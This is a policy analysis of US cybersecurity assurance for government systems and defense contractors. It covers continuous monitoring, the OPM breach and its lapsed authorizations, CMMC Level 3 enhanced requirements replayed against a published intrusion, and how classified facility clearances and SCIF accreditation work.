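An authorization to operate, like a CMMC certificate, is based on what assessors saw during one short period. Afterwards, administrators add servers, employees leave, vendors publish fixes and attackers discover new flaws. By the second year, the official who signed the authorization may be accepting the risk of a system that has changed considerably since the assessment.

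The government's main remedy is continuous monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a system's security regularly instead of waiting for the next review. (Continuous vetting of people who hold security clearances is a separate program.)

### From three-year reviews to ongoing authorization

*Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) summarizes NIST's six steps for securing a federal system. The agency that runs the system rates how much harm a breach would cause, selects controls to match, puts them in place and assesses them. A senior manager, the authorizing official, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, the agency monitors the controls while the system runs.

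Under the traditional cycle, agencies had to reauthorize each major system every three years. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002 also required them to assess controls at least once a year, but they did not have to decide again after each assessment whether the system should keep running.

Under ongoing authorization, the official makes that decision repeatedly, at agreed intervals or when something important changes, using recent data. An agency can adopt it for a system only if the system has passed a complete initial review and the agency has a program that monitors every control with suitable rigor and frequency. If an event raises the risk above the level the agency has agreed to tolerate, the official can order a new review. In November 2013, the White House budget office laid out a phased move to continuous monitoring with a 2017 deadline, according to FCW's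 *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014).

NIST SP 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), is the guide to this monitoring. It describes "continuous" as a loose term, because tools always collect data at intervals. Checking every aspect of every control all the time would be impractical, so each organization chooses what to check and how often.

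Automated tools supply much of the evidence:

- An inventory lists the servers, databases and other devices on the network.
- A vulnerability scanner examines each machine and reports software with known flaws. It needs a working login to look inside the machine properly.
- A configuration check compares a machine's settings with an approved baseline, such as a rule that turns off remote administration.
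- Patch records reveal how long known flaws stay open after the vendor has released a fix.
- An event-monitoring system combines logs from many machines and looks for suspicious patterns.

The inventory matters most, since a scanner can't report a flaw on a server that nobody told it to scan.

### How fast controls lapse

An example with invented figures shows the benefit of frequent checks. Suppose a contractor meets all 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 on the day of its assessment. Each month after that, every control has an independent 1 percent chance of lapsing, and the company makes repairs only when the next assessment is due.

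If each of 110 controls has a 1% chance of lapsing each month and no lapses are repaired, the expected number of lapsed controls after a year is 110 × (1 − 0.99¹²), or about 12. Just before a reassessment at three years, it is about 33. If the company instead checks and repairs every control monthly, it finds about one lapse each time (110 × 0.01).

By this arithmetic, the chance that all 110 controls are still in place after the first month is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33 percent, so a perfect score of 110 would probably be out of date within weeks.

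Real lapses are not independent, since one overworked administrator may neglect ten controls at once. They also differ in importance, as the CMMC point values reflect. Monthly checks help only if the company fixes the problems it finds.

Neither the 12 nor the one is an estimate of the chance that a state intruder gets in. An intruder who signs in with a real employee's credentials may not need any control to have lapsed. Lockheed Martin's attackers had valid token codes, and a monthly check would have missed them just as an assessment would. Scanners can also miss a new flaw, like the Flash flaw used against RSA, because they look for flaws already catalogued. Checking controls more often closes the easy routes, but a patient intelligence service can look for a route that was already open on the day of the assessment.

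Event monitoring, by contrast, looks for the intruder's behavior. Lockheed's analysts and the State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" rule both caught intruders this way. NIST's definition of continuous monitoring includes awareness of threats as well as vulnerabilities, so it covers this work. But an organization can report a full inventory and prompt patching every month and still have no one who is good at spotting a stolen account.

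### How intruders took the government's clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, held the files from background investigations for security clearances. OPM is not a contractor, but its inspector general published detailed audits of its authorizations before and after the breach.

Michael R. Esser, who led the inspector general's audits, told a House committee in June 2015 that some of the problems dated back to fiscal 2007 (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). In 2010 his office found that OPM's authorization documents were incomplete and inconsistent. OPM improved them, and the auditors dropped the issue in 2012. Renewals then fell behind, and in fiscal 2014 OPM missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 authorizations due.

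Those 11 were almost a quarter of OPM's 47 major systems. Two of them were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself, and two belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014*, published on November 12, 2014, recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down any system without a valid authorization. The chief information officer's staff agreed that authorizations should be current but disputed that the lapses were a "material weakness", the auditors' term for the most serious kind of problem. OPM did not shut down any of the systems.

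By then, intruders had already taken the clearance files. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) places the first known hostile access to OPM's network in July 2012. OPM learned of an intruder in March 2014 and decided to watch the intruder before acting. During that time, on May 7, a second intruder signed in as an employee of KeyPoint, a background-investigation contractor, and installed malware and a backdoor, according to Krebs on Security (2016). On May 27, OPM expelled the first intruder but missed the second.

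The second intruder moved through the network and obtained more powerful accounts. The theft of background files began on July 3 and continued into August, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). In October the hackers moved to an Interior Department data center where OPM kept personnel records, which they stole on December 15. They took fingerprint data around March 26, 2015.

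OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login, when a contractor on its security team noticed traffic linked to opmsecurity.org. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) reports that the breach affected 4.2 million people's personnel records and 21.5 million people's background files. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and that the suspects were based in China.

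In 2014, OPM had monitoring tools and a security operations center that ran around the clock. But Esser testified that some vulnerability scans didn't work because the scanners lacked the right logins, and that OPM never scanned some servers. The event-monitoring system received data from only 80 percent of the major systems. Several operating systems had no approved baseline to compare settings against. OPM also had no accurate central list of its servers and databases, so it could not have known how much its tools were missing.

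### Did the lapsed authorizations cause the loss?

The intruder used a contractor's stolen credentials, which renewing the authorization would not have changed. Testifying again in July 2015, Esser called an authorization "simply a piece of paper" that does not show a system is secure. He added that a system without one is significantly more likely to contain flaws, because the assessment required for authorization nearly always finds something serious.

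Some of the weaknesses an assessment would have found were already known. Federal agencies were supposed to require a smart card as a second login factor by the beginning of fiscal 2012. At the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card for network access, but none of its 47 major applications required one. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the committee's Republican majority wrote that OPM had neglected current authorizations and strong multifactor authentication "despite years of warnings from the inspector general".

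The history of e-QIP, the website where clearance applicants fill in their questionnaires, is stronger evidence that the lapses were mainly a symptom. An independent assessor examined e-QIP for its authorization in September 2012 and found 18 vulnerabilities that could have led to a breach. OPM planned to fix them within a year, but all 18 were still open when Esser testified in July 2015. On a three-year cycle, that authorization would have been valid throughout the thefts. Esser did not claim that the intruders used any of the vulnerabilities. Delays in fixing known weaknesses were typical at OPM. In fiscal 2012 and 2013, 22 of the 47 major systems had repairs more than 120 days overdue, and in fiscal 2014 the number was 38.

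The lapses may still have contributed, because an official asked to sign an authorization can refuse. When OPM put off renewals, no official had to approve password-only access to important applications. If a renewal had come due for the background-investigation systems early in 2014, an official might have required smart cards before signing. That would have made the KeyPoint login harder to exploit, although the intruder might have found another way in.

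The auditors suggested the shutdown too late to protect the clearance files. It might have protected the personnel records or fingerprints, but only if they depended on one of the 11 systems. The auditors listed those systems by the office that owned them, which doesn't show whether the records or fingerprints did. Shutting down clearance processing would also have disrupted the agencies waiting for clearances.

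The lapses therefore look more like a sign of weak management than the main cause. The committee's majority called the breach preventable and blamed OPM's leaders. Its Democrats blamed weak security requirements for contractors and argued that OPM had caught the intruders with its own advanced tools, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). The two sides also disagreed over whether OPM's chief information officer should lose her job. If the Democrats are right about the tools, better monitoring did detect the intruders, but about eight months after they had taken the clearance files.

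OPM's response to the breach temporarily weakened its authorizations. In April 2015 the chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or would expire by September 2016, because the agency planned to move its systems to a new environment and would have to reauthorize them anyway. Under White House guidance, extended authorizations were not valid. OPM later abandoned the move, which left many systems in the old environment without valid authorizations.

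In 2016 OPM tried to catch up with an "Authorization Sprint" that eventually covered 28 systems. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) found that the security plan for OPM's main network lacked relevant data about hardware and software, and that assessors had too little time and information to test the network properly. OPM acknowledged the problems and said it had wanted to reach an initial level of compliance. An outsider who counted valid authorizations would have seen a large improvement, even though the assessors still did not know enough about the systems.

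### Replacing the periodic check

OPM's experience helps in judging the current proposals, which rely more on automated evidence. In September 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, criticized CMMC's point-in-time checks and called for contractors' security to be continuous and to keep up with the threat. Harper reported that she cited attacks using frontier AI models as a reason for urgency.

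NIST's first condition for ongoing authorization is a complete initial review, and OPM acknowledged that continuous monitoring needs a current authorization as its baseline. While the Department's suspension of outside CMMC assessments lasts, most contractors have only their own self-assessment as a baseline. Continuous monitoring of these contractors would record changes from a starting point that nobody outside the company had checked.

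Cost is another difficulty. Dempsey and colleagues warned federal agencies in the 2011 guide that ongoing assessment could be "resource-intensive and time-consuming". A five-person machine shop would probably have to pay an outside IT firm to collect the data.

The government is trying continuous monitoring elsewhere. Under FedRAMP 20x, cloud providers report security indicators in a machine-readable form that software can check repeatedly. The Department of Defense introduced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in 2025 to make authorizing its own systems more automated and continuous. It is too early to judge 20x by its breach record, since FedRAMP issued the first full Class C certification only in 2026. Faster certification would save money, but it wouldn't be evidence that the certified services resist state attackers any better.

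Critics of continuous monitoring object that automated indicators measure what is easy to collect. A tool can count the days a server went unpatched, but it can't detect whether a digital escort understands the command he is typing or whether an analyst would question a strange login from a business partner. Managers who see a green dashboard every morning may also spend their budgets on keeping it green. Dempsey and colleagues shared some of this worry, cautioning that dashboards can create "a false sense of security" if nobody keeps checking that the measurements are still relevant.

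Suppose, in the earlier example, that tools can check only 60 of the 110 controls each month, and the other 50 wait three years for an assessor. The tools would find less than one lapse a month on average, so the dashboard would look excellent. But there would be about six lapsed controls after a year and about 16 by the end of the third, nearly all of them among the 50. That is half as many as without monthly checks, so the tools are worth having, but the dashboard would show almost none of the lapses that remain.

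Defenders of continuous monitoring can reply that NIST never meant tools to work alone. Dempsey, Ross and Stine listed reasons tools fall short, including that they don't cover every control or technology, and called for people to fill the gaps with manual checks at set intervals. For systems rated Moderate or High, someone independent must produce or analyze the evidence. Automation also lets an organization examine far more machines, and more consistently, than assessors could by hand. Periodic assessments have the same bias toward easy evidence, since a written policy is easier to check than an analyst's judgment. If software handles the patch counts, assessors have more time for difficult questions.

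The reply is convincing as long as the manual checks happen. At OPM they often didn't, and auditors found in 2014 that the agency had not adequately tested the security controls of all its systems. Contractors would also collect most of the data about themselves, and a company that left an old server off its inventory, by accident or on purpose, would send the government a clean report. An assessor could test for this by connecting an unlisted computer with a well-known flaw to the network and timing how long it takes to appear in the company's data.

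## What do the enhanced requirements for state-level threats add?

Checking controls more often does little against an intruder who signs in with a real employee's password. NIST wrote 35 requirements for that kind of attacker in the 2021 edition of its supplement, SP 800-172. CMMC Level 3, which the Department of Defense reserves for what GAO calls "critical CUI", adds 24 of them.

### Planning for an attacker who gets in

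NIST assumed that a state service with enough time and money would eventually get past a company's outer defenses. It organized the supplement around three aims. The company should make entry harder, for instance by refusing connections from devices it doesn't recognize. It should limit the damage an intruder can do by finding the intruder early and restricting what any one account can reach. It should also be able to keep working during an attack and restore its systems afterwards, which NIST calls cyber resiliency.

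The 110 basic requirements also include monitoring and incident response, but they don't specify what hours staff must watch the network or require anyone to search for intruders that the alarms missed.

The supplement binds a company only if an agency writes it into a contract. In the current edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Pillitteri and Ross (2026) write that NIST doesn't expect agencies to select every requirement. Each agency is supposed to choose based on its needs and its assessment of the risks.

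### Five requirements at work

A Level 3 company needs a 24-hour security operations center, a team that watches alerts from the company's computers and decides which ones to act on. Overnight coverage matters because 9 a.m. in Beijing is evening on the US east coast, so an intruder who works office hours in China is active when most American staff have gone home.

Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. The Department softened the requirement by allowing remote and on-call staff. A company can therefore comply if software alerts an on-call engineer overnight, but this works only if the software detects the suspicious activity. The company must also have a response team that it can deploy within 24 hours.

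Threat hunters assume that an intruder is already inside and look for traces of activity that set off no alert. A hunter who suspects that an intruder is reading mail through a forgotten account might list every account that can open other people's mailboxes. At the defense company in CISA's second advisory, that search could have turned up the printer service account. The rule in the Federal Register requires companies to hunt "on an on-going aperiodic basis" or when something prompts it. Irregular timing makes it harder for an intruder to avoid detection by staying inactive during a hunt, but the rule sets no minimum number of hunts.

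Suppose, for illustration, that hunters search once a month and have a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular intruder each time. The intruder's chance of going undetected through ten searches is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so a ten-month stay becomes unlikely. But the intruder still has a 70 percent chance of getting past the first search, and may already have copied the most valuable files by then. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the searches as independent, and an intruder who looks like an ordinary administrator in one search will probably look like one in the next.

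In an ordinary risk assessment, a company lists what could go wrong and how much damage it would do. At Level 3, it must also use threat intelligence, which is information about how particular attackers operate. For example, US agencies described how Russian hackers used a Microsoft 365 administrator's account to give an application access to every SharePoint page. A contractor could then check which of its own applications had such access and who could grant it. The company must use open or commercial sources and any intelligence the Department provides. But the Department may not provide much, because such information can be classified, as it was when the Navy investigator warned QinetiQ.

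The isolation requirement lets a company use physical isolation, logical isolation or both, so a well-configured firewall can be enough. Under two related requirements, the company must also control how information moves between connected networks of different sensitivity and allow access only from equipment that it owns or has issued. The access rule would stop an employee from opening a protected drawing through a remote desktop on a personal computer, but not an intruder who had taken over the employee's company laptop.

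Finally, the company must arrange a penetration test, in which experts try to break in, at least once a year or when it makes significant security changes. A penetration tester tries to get around multifactor authentication, which an assessor checks by watching someone log in correctly. At QinetiQ, a tester with one administrator's stolen password could have shown within minutes that the remote access system would accept it. The rule requires tests by experts as well as automated scanning.

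A test is still easier for a company to withstand than a state campaign. Testers usually have a few weeks and a list of systems they may attack, which seldom includes other companies' systems. Lockheed Martin's attackers first stole information from RSA and then used a business partner's credentials.

### The eleven that the Department left out

The CMMC rule keeps NIST's numbering, so a comparison with the 2021 edition shows which requirements are missing from Level 3.

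| NIST number | Omitted requirement |
|---|---|
| 3.1.1e | Two people must approve critical or sensitive operations |
| 3.5.2e | Automated password management for systems that can't use multifactor authentication |
| 3.9.1e | Enhanced screening of individuals, with periodic reviews of their access to CUI |
| 3.13.1e | Diverse system components, so that malicious code can't spread as far |
| 3.13.2e | Changes that make the company's systems less predictable |
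| 3.13.3e | Ways to confuse and mislead attackers |
| 3.13.5e | Moving system functions or resources from place to place |
| 3.14.2e | Ongoing monitoring for anomalous or suspicious behavior |
| 3.14.4e | Regularly restoring systems from a known, trusted state |
| 3.14.5e | Regular reviews of stored data and removal of CUI that nobody needs |
| 3.14.7e | Verifying that critical software, firmware and hardware work correctly |

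The requirements that the Department left out of Level 3 include dual authorization, system diversity, deception and enhanced personnel screening. It dropped four of NIST's five requirements on system and communications protection and kept all seven on risk assessment. The Level 3 requirements therefore apply more to the work of a company's analysts and planners than to the design of its network.

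The regulation lists the 24 chosen requirements without giving reasons for omitting the others. Cost and practicality could explain several of the omissions. A company that ran two operating systems for diversity would have to secure both, which a small IT staff might not do well. Frequent, unpredictable changes would also make it harder for the company's own analysts to recognize normal activity. Dual authorization is impossible at a firm like the Australian one, where one person ran all the IT.

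Dropping the monitoring requirement probably matters little, because companies at Level 2 must already monitor their systems and the operations center does the same work around the clock. Three other omissions are harder to defend:

- Deception can be cheap. A company can create an administrator account that no employee ever uses and treat any login to it as an alarm. A decoy like this works even against an intruder with valid passwords, whom other monitoring tends to miss.
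- Dual authorization would have put an obstacle in front of the Russian hackers who signed in to Microsoft 365 as a global administrator. They would have needed to control a second administrator's account, or fool its owner, before giving an application access to everyone's files.
- Removing old CUI reduces what an intruder can take. The Navy contractor's undersea-warfare files were reportedly more sensitive in combination, and a contractor that deletes the files from finished work has less to combine.

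A company can adopt any of these voluntarily, but a Level 3 assessor wouldn't check them. A company that spends heavily on the 24 may also have little left for the others.

### A new edition and a suspended level

NIST replaced the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 with Revision 3 on May 13, 2026. It skipped Revision 2 in a one-time change to match the latest revision number of SP 800-171 (NIST, 2026). The assessment procedures now come from those for SP 800-53, NIST's main control catalog. NIST said the 2025 draft included new requirements that support cyber resiliency, the supplement's third aim. Risk Academy's *NIST updates SP 800-172 to strengthen segmentation, resilience, and supply chain security* lists access management, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security among the expanded areas.

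ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, a page by a company that sells compliance documents, gives a total of 115 requirements for the new edition, up from 35 in 2021. The increase doesn't necessarily make the new edition three times as demanding, because NIST may have split some broad requirements into several narrow ones, and an agency will still choose only some of them.

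Revision 3 doesn't change Level 3 for now, because the CMMC rule names the February 2021 edition. To adopt Revision 3, the Department would have to amend the rule and choose again from the longer list, and it could then reconsider deception and dual authorization. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, nevertheless advises companies to plan for the new controls before the Department adopts them.

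Few companies have had a reason to seek Level 3 status, because the Department suspended the rollout in July 2026, before program offices could start requiring it. Under the rule's timetable, they could have required it at their discretion from November 10, 2026, and would have had to require it for all applicable contracts a year later. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) gives the same 2027 date for Level 3 certification.

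The timetable had put Level 3 last. A company needs a final Level 2 certificate from a private assessor, covering the same systems, before DIBCAC will assess it for Level 3. According to the Federal Register, DIBCAC had assessed 357 organizations by October 2024, including the Department's major prime contractors. But it had checked them against SP 800-171, so the number doesn't show how many could meet the enhanced requirements.

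The July memos placed all pending and future milestones "in abeyance until further notice", according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) notes that Level 3 assessments already scheduled might still go ahead. MeriTalk reported that the suspension was still in force in mid-November.

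Companies with the most sensitive unclassified work therefore have to meet the same 110 requirements as a small machine shop that handles CUI, and most of them assess themselves. Program managers may still "require additional cybersecurity protections" where law and regulation allow, which may let them write some enhanced requirements directly into a contract. The contractor would have to meet those requirements, but nobody would routinely check that it did without a Level 3 assessment.

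The Department's main argument for the suspension was the burden on small businesses. That argument is weaker for Level 3, which was meant for a limited set of contracts and used government assessors. A shortage of private assessors would still have delayed Level 3, because each company first needs a Level 2 assessment from a private assessor.

### Replaying an intrusion against Level 3

Nobody can yet compare the breach records of Level 3 companies with those of others. The best alternative is to work out what the 24 requirements would have done at each step of a published intrusion. CISA's account of the unnamed defense company, where intruders first appeared in January 2021 and still had access a year later, is detailed enough for this. The assessments below assume that the company had met Level 3 properly.

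| Step in the intrusion | Most relevant Level 3 requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the email server by an unknown route | Access only from company devices, if the route was a stolen password | Untouched if the intruders exploited a flaw in the server |
| Searched mailboxes within four hours and used an administrator's account | 24-hour operations center | Detected, but probably after they had read some mail |
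| Explored the network for three days with ordinary Windows commands | Threat hunting | Detected, if hunters questioned the administrator's behavior |
| Compressed contract files with a disguised program | Automated analysis in support of the analysts | Detected, if the tools looked at behavior as well as file names |
| Installed 17 webshells through four flaws in the email server | Automated detection of unauthorized components | Entry untouched; the webshells detected |
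| Uploaded files to a OneDrive folder | Isolation and control of information transfers | Prevented, if the isolated network couldn't reach outside clouds |
| Kept access, probably with legitimate passwords | Ban on unknown devices | Prevented, if the intruders used their own computers |

Only two steps are in the "prevented" category, and whether each would be prevented depends on how strictly the company applied the requirement. Most of the benefit would come from detection, as NIST intended.

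Level 3 would probably not have saved all the email, because it allows 24 hours for a response team to deploy and the intruders searched mailboxes within four hours of reaching the server. Threat hunting could have protected more of the contract files, because the intruders didn't gather the first batch until February and took the remaining sensitive files between late July and mid-October. Hunters who found the intruders by the end of January could have saved nearly all the contract data, and those who took until June could still have saved the last batch.

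This exercise favors Level 3 because it assumes the intruders would have behaved the same way against stronger defenses. They chose methods that worked on the network they found. Against a company with threat hunters and a security operations center, capable intruders might have copied less at a time, worked through one employee's company laptop, or gone after a supplier. Two of the 24 requirements oblige a company to plan for, assess and monitor supply chain risk, but meeting them wouldn't have alerted Lockheed to the theft of RSA's token secrets before RSA disclosed it.

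There is therefore a stronger case that Level 3 would limit losses than that it would keep attackers out. It would make intrusions lasting years, like those at QinetiQ, much less likely. But attackers need far less time inside when they know which files to take, as Su Bin's partners did after he marked their file lists.

### Does the capability work?

All of these verdicts depend on people doing their jobs well, and a Level 3 assessment gives only indirect evidence of that. Assessors are supposed to judge whether controls work as intended, but according to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the score measures a company's "implementation status".

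An assessor can check the operations center by reading the staff roster, interviewing the analysts and reviewing how they handled past alerts. A thorough assessor might also set off a test alarm at night to see whether the engineer on call answers. But the requirement sets no limit on how long an intruder may go unnoticed and no share of simulated attacks that the analysts must catch. A center that answers every alarm would meet it even if the analysts failed to notice a partner reading the wrong files.

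Penetration testing comes closest to a trial against a skilled attacker, but a company meets the requirement by conducting the test, even if the testers get in easily. The company arranges the test, and the rule sets no minimum for the testers' skill or for how long they must try. The company must then fix what the testers found, but OPM put off such fixes for years after its own assessments.

The company must also assess how effective its security solutions are at least once a year, in light of current threat intelligence. This is the only Level 3 requirement whose wording directly addresses whether defenses work, and the company does the assessment itself.

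A government assessor could learn more by comparing the penetration testers' log of what they did with the operations center's log of what its analysts noticed over the same days. If the testers copied files on Monday and the analysts raised no alarm until Friday, the assessor would know roughly how long a real intruder could have gone undetected. The comparison would cost little because the company would already have paid for the test.

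There are good reasons, however, not to make a certificate depend on the result of a simulated attack. Suppose one company's analysts catch 70 percent of skilled intruders and another's catch 40 percent. In a single test, the weaker team would have a 40 percent chance of passing and the stronger team a 30 percent chance of failing. An assessor would need many tests to tell them apart reliably, and would have to repeat them as staff changed. Companies would also have an incentive to hire testers who go easy on them. A staff roster is weaker evidence, but two assessors will usually draw the same conclusion from it.

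## What does accreditation for classified work check, and has it held?

CMMC, even at its suspended top level, covers only unclassified networks. For classified work the government uses an older program, whose rules are now in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) gave those rules the force of regulation from February 24, 2021. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Department and for other agencies that have signed up.

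### From sponsor to clearance

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for real government work, which can include bidding for a contract. A firm such as an AI developer therefore can't seek a clearance just to have its security checked.

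DCSA then checks that the company exists under US law, is located in the United States and has a record of lawful dealing. Three officials need personal clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior manager who answers for the security program, the facility security officer who runs it, and the head of a program to spot employees who might misuse their access. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Other owners and directors with influence over the company must also get clearances, unless the board formally excludes them from access to classified information.

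The company also reports its foreign ties on a standard form. Officials weigh the size of any foreign stake, the foreign government's record of spying on the United States and the sensitivity of the information. If a foreign interest has power over the company, the company gets no clearance until it accepts an arrangement that limits that power. The Code of Federal Regulations describes several such arrangements for foreign shareholders.

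| Arrangement | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat | Its shares, while the board certifies that it can't get at classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Its seat, alongside at least one cleared US citizen from outside the company |
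| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A minority of the board and a direct voice in business decisions |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company | A possible veto over matters such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy, while cleared US citizens vote its shares |

Under a special security agreement, the government generally must decide separately whether the company may see the most sensitive categories of information, such as top secret material. The proxy arrangement has no such limit, but according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the US company must be able to run as a business independent of its foreign investor.

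QinetiQ North America had a proxy board to limit its British parent's control, but the board was not designed to stop the Chinese hackers already in the company's office network.

### Safes, computers and inspectors

A clearance makes a company eligible to see classified information, but the company needs a separate approval of its safeguards to store any. It must have a way to deter and detect people who carry classified material in or out without authority. At the end of the last shift, staff must check that they have secured any classified material they took out of storage.

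A contractor's classified computer systems need their own authorization under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information system security*. DCSA (2020) took its procedure from the NIST publications that federal agencies use, including SP 800-53, the catalog of controls on which FedRAMP is based. The controls on a classified system therefore resemble those on an authorized commercial cloud. The main difference is that the classified system is cut off from the public internet.

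After that, DCSA reviews the company's security periodically. It usually gives notice, but its inspectors may arrive unannounced and may examine any area or container under the company's control. The rule sets no minimum frequency for these reviews. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify to the government that it has corrected any problems it found.

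### What officials examine in a secure room

Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, may be stored, used or discussed only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A SCIF is a room or building that an intelligence agency has accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 705. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, in 2010.

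The accrediting official or a deputy inspects the room before anyone uses it. According to ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the official also reviews a detailed checklist of the room's features, its operating procedures and emergency plans, and a plan for keeping the construction work secure. The construction plan matters because a builder could plant a listening device in a wall before the room holds any secrets.

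Computers and cables also give off faint signals that an eavesdropper can pick up from outside, so a certified specialist in TEMPEST, the field that deals with such leaks, reviews the room's protection against them. The accrediting official decides whether a search for hidden listening devices is needed.

The accreditation letter lists the room's approved uses. One room may be approved for storing documents in locked containers but not for conversations, while another has enough soundproofing for amplified speech. The letter also lists any waivers. An official other than the accreditor must approve these, which is a useful check when the accreditor is under pressure to open the room. Other intelligence agencies must accept a room that has no waivers, much as agencies reuse a FedRAMP authorization.

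Officials re-evaluate each room at least every five years. But the directive let rooms already in use continue under the older standards until their next accreditation, so two accredited rooms can differ considerably. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all rooms to meet the current standard by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). A memo of May 4, 2026, removed a planning mechanism that contractors had tied to that date, but they are still expected to upgrade (Cushman & Wakefield, a real estate firm that advises on such rooms). Rooms that meet only the older standards may therefore stay in use after 2028.

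None of the listed steps involves someone trying to break in or listen from outside. The accreditation letter covers only the room, so any computer network inside needs its own authorization.

### How this differs from CMMC

Keeping classified systems on a separate network probably matters most. Someone in Moscow with a stolen password, like those used in the Russian campaign of 2020 to 2022, cannot use it on a classified system without also reaching a machine connected to that system.

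The inspectors also work for the government, so a company can't choose and pay them as it does a C3PAO.

Cleared companies also exchange counterintelligence information with the government. They must tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of their sites and DCSA about suspicious contacts with cleared staff. A defense contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on an approved classified system, describe the method, and provide a sample of any malicious software it has isolated. In return, it can receive classified warnings, and under the rule, its senior manager is expected to act on them. These warnings depend on officials choosing to share information, and the Navy agent who warned QinetiQ shared very little.

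Finally, the government can revoke a company's clearance, which requires the company to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A milder step, invalidation, bars the company from new classified work but lets it continue existing contracts if the customer agrees. Officials may hesitate to use either against a company whose product they need, but a supplier that depends on classified contracts would find the threat hard to ignore.

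These advantages are mostly limited to the classified system. Under the rule, compliance with CUI requirements is outside the program's scope, but DCSA may assess how a cleared company handles CUI alongside a review if a classified contract covers that information and the company has been given the criteria.

### Few known thefts, and what hides the rest

Few remote thefts from contractors' classified systems are publicly known. This doesn't include cases where cleared employees carried secrets out. One reason may be that these systems are kept separate from unclassified networks, as the F-35 case suggests, but governments may also keep such thefts secret.

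The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that few such thefts happened if they would usually become public. Suppose there had been ten, each with a 30 percent chance of reaching the press. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. If each had only a 5 percent chance, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence. Nobody outside the government knows how often such thefts become public, but an episode on the military's own networks suggests the rate could be low.

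In 2008 a worm called agent.btz got into classified US military networks. Security researchers wrote publicly about the worm that November, but the Defense Department kept the incident classified until August 2010, when William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, confirmed in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* how far it had gone. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010).

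The worm could travel on a thumb drive, so it needed no connection between the networks. Someone in the Middle East used one to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one, Lynn said in a talk reported by CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School. Windows could automatically run a program from a newly connected drive, so the worm could start as soon as someone plugged the drive into a classified machine. It then spread undetected on both kinds of network. Until then, Lynn said, the Department had not believed that anyone could get into its classified networks.

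The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to clean out the worm, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some people involved doubted that. In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security linked the worm to Russian intelligence services. SecurityWeek reported that Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos thought it neither sophisticated nor very dangerous, since users could defeat it by turning off the automatic-start feature. If he is right, the episode reflects worse on the networks' defenses, because a fairly ordinary worm crossed the gap and then went unnoticed.

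An intruder who crosses the gap still needs a way to get files out, either a second drive to carry them back or an internet connection that shouldn't exist. Lynn wrote that the worm had set up a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to foreign servers, which does not establish that any did. He also wrote that adversaries had taken thousands of files, including operational plans, from the Department, its industry partners and its allies, but he did not say how many, if any, came from classified systems.

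The infected networks belonged to the military, but contractors' staff also carry devices into restricted areas. In January 2008 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that a laboratory employee had taken an unclassified laptop into a restricted area at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. Staff did not report it for six days, and as many as 37 other laptops may have been brought in improperly. The office's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), written after a much more embarrassing failure at the same site, lists this finding among several others.

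Separation therefore seems to make remote theft much harder but not impossible. The small number of public cases supports this only weakly.

### Three protesters at Y-12

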